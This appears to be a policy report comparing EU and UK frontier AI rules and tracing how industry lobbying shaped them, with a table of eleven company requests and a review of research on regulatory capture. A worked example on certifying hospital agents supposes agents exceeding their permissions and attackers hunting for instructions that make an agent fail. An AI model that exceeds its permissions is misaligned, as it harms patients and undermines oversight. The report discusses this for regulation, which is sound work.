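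*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, recommends legal duties on frontier developers in addition to rules on how organisations use AI. It also recommends aligning these duties with EU requirements and the Seoul commitments, which would reduce the patchwork of rules that worries CEPA. The study acknowledges that strict, broad British rules could deny people useful products without making the world much safer.

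*From Turing to Tomorrow* also suggests that an independent regulator could enforce the rules while AISI remained a separate source of expertise, like the National Cyber Security Centre. Separation could help AISI keep companies' trust, since developers may share more with a tester that cannot fine them. However, AISI would have to pass serious findings to the regulator, and companies would know this when deciding what to share voluntarily.

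*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI governance, rates AISI's accountability as "adequate". It considers the institute more transparent than any other voluntary regime because of its published evaluations and free testing software, Inspect. But it finds that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses access before release. Five months later, the public learned from press reports that AISI had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

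The EU publishes its rules in advance, so a new developer can work out its deadlines before it starts training. The UK's AISI negotiates access to models privately, and its published results don't show how many it asked for and did not get.

All of these studies except CEPA's appeared before the Commission could enforce the model rules, so they compared British testing with EU powers that the Commission had not yet used. Christoph, also writing before enforcement, called those powers "among the most far-reaching" that any government had claimed over frontier AI, but cautioned that they could produce paperwork with no useful safety information. So far, AISI has told the public more about what frontier models can do, but only the EU has a legal remedy if a developer stops cooperating.

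The AI Office and AISI could work together. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds that their mandates overlap and sets out four levels of engagement: collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. In the hospital example, AISI might find a fault through testing, and the Commission might then order the developer to correct it. But companies volunteer their models for AISI's tests, and they might share less if the findings could lead to a European fine.

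The EU and the UK belong to an international network of government testing bodies, along with the United States, Japan and South Korea. Christoph describes the network as developing shared evaluation methods, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that American withdrawal from joint testing has made its coordinating role "increasingly nominal". If the network does agree on common methods, a developer could run one set of tests for several governments, though each government would still have to decide what to do about the results.

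### Gaps that both jurisdictions share

Neither the EU nor the UK has defined an acceptable level of risk for frontier models. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for certifying AI systems, finds that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or specifies how to verify that a system meets the limit.

A numerical limit would be demanding to check. Suppose a regulator allowed hospital agents to exceed their permissions in no more than one task in 10,000. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for tests in which nothing goes wrong: with 95% confidence, the true failure rate is below about 3 divided by the number of tests. The number of tests needed is therefore:

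3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000

The agent would have to complete about 30,000 tasks without failing. The tasks would also have to resemble the agent's real work, which is hard to ensure when hospitals differ and developers update their models every few months. The calculation also doesn't work for deliberate attacks, because an attacker keeps searching for an instruction that makes the agent fail. For some catastrophic risks, such as help with a biological weapon, even one failure in 10,000 could be far too many.

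Both frameworks also have a gap in how they cover companies' internal use of models, and the gap is wider in Britain. The EU requires early notice of the largest models, whereas British officials may not know that a model exists. Officials in both places have to rely heavily on what a company tells them about how it uses its models. Narayan has said that the government will explore whether British expertise in computer hardware could help outsiders verify developers' claims about how they build and run their models. He did not announce a requirement for companies to allow such checks.

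Open-weight models create a different problem because the developer loses control of them on release. Suppose the developer in the example had published its model's weights on 1 June. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk would still have applied. But the software firm could have run the model on its own computers, and the developer would have had no logs from the night the patient died. The Code's reporting deadline starts only when the developer learns of the model's role, which might be months later or never.

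AISI's one advantage in this case would be that it could download the weights, remove the safeguards and test the model without asking the developer, though by then anyone else could do the same.

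## How far industry recommendations shaped the rules

Companies won some narrow changes to the EU's rules but mostly failed to stop or replace whole sets of duties. Their influence in Britain is harder to judge, because ministers have published neither a frontier AI bill nor what companies told them about one.

### Eleven requests and their outcomes

| Who asked, and when | Request | Outcome | Evidence that the request caused the outcome |
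|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2022 | Exempt general-purpose systems if the provider rules out high-risk uses and takes precautions against misuse | Rejected | Not applicable |
| OpenAI, September 2022 | Keep tools that only help a person draft a job description or exam question out of the high-risk category | Largely adopted | Moderate: OpenAI described the problem before lawmakers added the exemption, but no official has explained why they did |
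| techUK, 2023 | Leave AI to existing British regulators | Adopted | Very weak: the government had already proposed this |
| 15 trade associations led by CCIA Europe, September 2023 | No rules for foundation models as such | Rejected | Not applicable |
| American technology companies, before 2025 | Make ISO/IEC 42001 the AI Act's standard on quality management | Rejected, though some parts survived | Not applicable |
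| Google and Microsoft, early 2025 | Make large-scale discrimination an optional risk in the Code | Partly adopted | Moderate: the next draft made the change, but the drafters gave their own reason |
| Microsoft, April 2025 | Drop the separate early report on each new model | Adopted | Fairly strong: the request was specific and the next text omitted the report |
| Microsoft, April 2025 | Make outside testing before release optional | Partly adopted: compulsory, with exceptions | Weak to moderate: the exceptions resemble two of Microsoft's conditions |
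| DigitalEurope and Dot Europe, autumn 2025 | End public registration of systems that providers consider not to be high-risk | Rejected, after the Commission had proposed it | Moderate for the proposal; not applicable to the final law |
| CCIA and DigitalEurope, autumn 2025 | Delay the high-risk rules until at least 12 months after standards or guidance are ready | Partly adopted: a delay to fixed dates | Weak to moderate: the standards were late and other companies had already asked for a pause |
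| Google and the Information Technology Industry Council, autumn 2025 | Allow the use of sensitive data to correct bias in all AI systems | Adopted, with safeguards | Moderate: the request was specific, but there was also a good independent reason for the change |

Companies got all or most of what they wanted in four of the eleven cases and part of it in three. They made many other requests that nobody has traced, so these figures are not a success rate.

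Three of the four rejected requests would have removed or replaced a large part of the rules, while most of the successful ones changed a clause or a condition. Officials may find details easier to concede than principles. Narrow requests also attract less opposition. Rights groups, MEPs and national governments argued about whether to regulate models, but far fewer people paid attention when an early report to the AI Office was dropped from the Code.

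The Code's drafters published three drafts, so outsiders can see roughly when a phrase was added or removed. This makes company influence easier to find in the Code than in British policy, where it may be just as great. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* counts 161 recorded meetings between the technology industry and British ministers or senior officials from July to December 2024. It also reports that Google's AI chief was invited to "sense check" Labour's new AI policy weeks after the election.

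In January 2026 an MP asked whether AI companies had made representations about the content or timing of the AI bill. Narayan replied that the government talks to many groups, including AI companies, and publishes lists of ministers' meetings (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*). Those lists give too little detail to settle the question. For example, the technology department's list for late 2025 describes one meeting with Microsoft only as an "introductory meeting to discuss UK Tech landscape" (DSIT, 2026).

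Journalists have found much better evidence in a case outside AI safety. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that Microsoft and DigitalEurope secured a provision that keeps information about individual data centres' environmental impact from the public. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, Microsoft had warned the Commission that campaign groups could otherwise get the raw data through access-to-information requests. The industry request, its motive and the resulting provision are all public, whereas at least one of these is missing for most requests about AI safety rules.

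### Research on corporate influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews about industry influence on American AI policy, conducted in early 2024. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics and think tank researchers, including three people from EU organisations and one from a British one, but nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewers asked which methods of influence mattered most. Agenda-setting, which means steering the problems and solutions that officials discuss, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academia in ten and control over information in nine.

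Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none at all, than about large companies using strict rules to keep out competitors. The sample was small and not random, and the researchers warn their findings may not apply outside the United States.

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as an outcome of industry influence that harms the public interest. If Google caused the EU to allow wider use of sensitive data, that was influence, but it was capture only if the public is worse off as a result. Two people who agree on the facts of the lobbying will therefore disagree about capture if one thinks the change will reduce discrimination and the other thinks it will mainly feed training datasets. The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, and preventing harm was the only one raised in more than half of the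 interviews.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reach the much more alarming conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Of these articles, 75 came from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and 25 from a collection that researchers had shared with one another. The most common justification for weaker rules, found in 16% of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

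The count depends heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from their own collection but in only 3% of those from Reuters. Sorting articles into categories also required a lot of judgment. Two people read each article separately, and in 35 of the 100 they did not agree on a single mechanism until they had discussed the article. The list of mechanisms includes breaking existing laws, such as copyright law, which is serious but different from influencing a new rule. Birhane and colleagues say their study does not measure how much capture occurs or show that any mechanism caused a regulatory outcome.

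A third study offers an explanation other than lobbying. *What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compares replies to the Commission's 2020 consultation on AI with the Act adopted in 2024. Lake groups the replies by belief rather than by type of organisation, and finds that the groups span industry, civil society and public authorities. Ideas about oversight, regulatory design and administrative responsibility were more visible in the final law than broad statements about values or economic strategy. Lake attributes this to "institutional filtering", in which vague ideas drop out, whoever proposes them, because EU law has to consist of enforceable duties.

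Filtering probably explains some of the gap between the consultation and the law, but it does not rule out company influence. A company with a large legal team can write its request as a ready-made clause, which is the form most likely to pass the filter. But precise drafting was not enough by itself, since lawmakers rejected OpenAI's precise replacement wording in 2022. The consultation also came before anyone had proposed the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it cannot show how companies affected those rules.

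Consultation replies can also mislead by overstating an organisation's concerns. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) examines 857 submissions on EU AI regulation from February 2020 to April 2021. In 348 of them, respondents both wrote comments and rated their concern about safety and rights from 0 to 5, so the researchers could check language models' readings of the text against the ratings. The study suggests that business associations may exaggerate their concerns in public when they are unsure that private contacts will work. If so, a forceful reply may come from an organisation with little influence, while a company with good access has less need to write one.

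### Recurring forms of influence

Companies often tried to narrow a duty instead of opposing it outright. OpenAI did this on assistive hiring tools, and Google and Microsoft did it on discrimination. The Council of Europe treaty also became narrower in scope, but the known pressure to narrow it came from governments.

European executives also proposed, in their 2023 open letter, keeping detail out of the law. The Act left much of the detail to the Code and to technical standards, where companies had closer access to the drafters than they had in Parliament. But this also put specialists in catastrophic risk in charge of the Code's safety chapter, and they kept outside testing compulsory despite Microsoft's objections.

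Delaying a rule can help a company even if the rule never changes, because the company avoids compliance costs in the meantime. The EU postponed its high-risk rules, and Britain has repeatedly put off its frontier AI bill. An EU think tank employee interviewed for the study by Wei and colleagues suggested that some companies might be deliberately slowing down the bodies that write AI standards, but nobody has produced a document to support this.

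The most far-reaching company contribution was Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, a template that helped to shape the British government's guidance, the Seoul commitments and the EU's Code. An executive at an American think tank told Wei and colleagues that company announcements of this kind "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to copy what it already does because it then has little more to spend, while its competitors have to catch up. But copying a company's policy can also make the rules stricter for that company, as the Code did for Anthropic.

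Companies also benefit when a framework depends on their cooperation. AISI needs developers to provide unreleased models, and the Code needed companies to sign it. A day after the Commission published the final Code, Meta, Google and OpenAI had still not said whether they would sign, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. By then it was too late to change the text, but the drafters had known for months that some companies might refuse. Jonathan Reynolds opposed a British testing law partly because he feared losing access to models, and a minister can have that fear even if no company makes an explicit threat.

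### Other explanations

Governments had their own reasons to want lighter rules, above all economic growth. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Commissioner Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". Corporate Europe Observatory points out that Meta and Google had criticised the Code a week earlier, so she may have been responding to them. But the Commission's simplification programme went well beyond technology, so the Commission would probably have looked for cuts in digital law without prompting from Google.

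British policy has also survived a change of government. In December 2025 Liz Kendall all but confirmed that there would be no AI bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025), and ministers hoped to deal with some harms through online safety law. Andy Burnham's team then came in with doubts about "unfettered tech boosterism", in the words of a committee chair citing the Financial Times in evidence published by the UK Parliament. By August 2026 the new government was suggesting it might regulate if voluntary measures fell short, according to TLT (2026), a law firm. It has still not introduced a bill, so the close relationship between technology companies and Starmer's advisers cannot fully explain the lack of one.

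Party politics also mattered in the European Parliament. *EU lawmakers' political priorities take shape in AI Act amendments* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes a clear divide between right and left over the Digital Omnibus. Centrist and conservative MEPs wanted to remove all industrial uses of AI from the Act, while progressive groups wanted to undo most of the Commission's proposals and strengthen enforcement. The decision to regulate AI in machinery mainly through the machinery law fell between the two positions.

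Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that Meta met MEPs from three right-wing and far-right groups 38 times in the current term, compared with one meeting with a far-right MEP in the previous term. The Omnibus was a major topic of the meetings. Parliament passed the final text of the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* (2026). The meetings may have affected particular amendments, but most of the MEPs who voted for it belonged to other groups.

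American pressure influenced policy more in Britain than in the EU. In Britain it affected AISI's access to models and, according to Labour sources, the timing of the bill. The American mission to the EU asked the Commission to pause the AI Act, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, but the duties for general-purpose models still began on time.

Practical difficulty is the best alternative explanation for the delay to the high-risk rules. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), attributes the changes to sustained industry pressure and to doubts that the EU could issue its guidance in time. The pattern of the delay supports the second reason, because the EU postponed the rules that lacked finished standards but kept to its timetable for the model rules, for which companies already had a Code. But missing standards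 do not explain why the Commission also proposed to abolish a public register. The trade associations' requests explain that change more convincingly.

### Divisions within the industry

Companies often wanted different things. In the United States, all the leading developers opposed strong regulation to some degree, according to *AI companies’ policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a critical overview by an outside observer. But all except Anthropic wanted federal law to override state AI laws even without an adequate federal framework to replace them. The leading American companies also split over whether to sign the EU's Code.

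European start-ups presented themselves as rivals of the American companies, though their interests overlapped. Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules in the AI Act, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) concluded that Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the large technology companies had together captured the process.

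That conclusion goes too far, since the final Act includes the binding, two-tier rules that Mistral had opposed. Mistral's business deal with Microsoft weakens the argument that lighter rules would mainly help Europe compete with American companies, but it doesn't show that Mistral was lobbying on Microsoft's behalf.

Manufacturers are in a different position because many of them buy AI models from other companies. In the 2023 open letter, more than 160 executives warned of disproportionate liability as well as high compliance costs, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025). A carmaker wants fewer duties for its own products, but it benefits if the developer of a model it buys has to explain how the model works and accept some responsibility for its faults. Developers would rather leave that responsibility with the companies that use their models. The centrist and conservative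 MEPs Bertuzzi describes wanted to exclude industrial uses and strengthen duties along the supply chain, a combination that would probably suit manufacturers better than developers.

These divisions make influence harder to infer. If developers and manufacturers ask for opposite things, whatever lawmakers decide will match some company's submission. Trade associations can also hide the disagreements. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that large companies may have more say than small ones over an association's position, and that governments tend to defer to what looks like a consensus.

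### Expertise and dependence

Regulators need some of what companies know. If the Code's drafters had ignored Microsoft's warning about the shortage of outside evaluators, for example, they could have delayed releases without making any model safer. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, especially when it gives regulators technical knowledge and a clearer view of what companies are doing.

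Others see this dependence as the source of the problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. It also argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials can also lose a technical argument even when they are right about the policy. The former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating military strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

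Wei and colleagues recommend keeping companies involved but giving governments and civil society more expertise of their own, with funding that does not come from industry. They also recommend stricter rules on officials who leave for company jobs, and earlier access for outside groups. An interviewee from an EU think tank said the stage before a proposal is drafted may matter most, because it determines what the draft looks like. But consultation takes time, and strict limits on changing jobs could keep engineers out of government. Most interviewees also doubted that disclosing lobbying would be enough. More expertise also would not give a body like AISI access to unreleased models, which is why British MPs want a legal right to it.

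Birhane and colleagues want more distance between governments and companies. They draw on tobacco control, where reformers have called for binding rules on contacts between officials and the industry. They also support independent audits, investigative journalism and public campaigns. The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because a health inspector can buy a cigarette in any shop, while nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's help. Strict limits on contact would therefore work better for ministers and lobbyists than for engineers testing a model together.

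*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the risk of capture as a reason to prefer private governance to a central AI regulator. It argues that a central regulator would face pressure not only from AI companies but also from groups whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and the media. The warning about these other groups is useful because studies of AI lobbying concentrate on technology companies. But private bodies can be captured too. Several experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues worried about the independence of AI auditors and standards bodies. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, participants mostly disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation through standards.

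Better records would help people on every side of this argument, but officials have to keep them. Even a complete register of formal meetings would miss a request that an executive sent to a commissioner's phone. In 2022 a journalist asked the Commission for text messages between Ursula von der Leyen and the chief executive of Pfizer, and the Commission replied that it held none. In May 2025 an EU court found that the Commission had given no plausible explanation for not having them. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* discusses the case and warns that newer rules could shield large technology companies from scrutiny.
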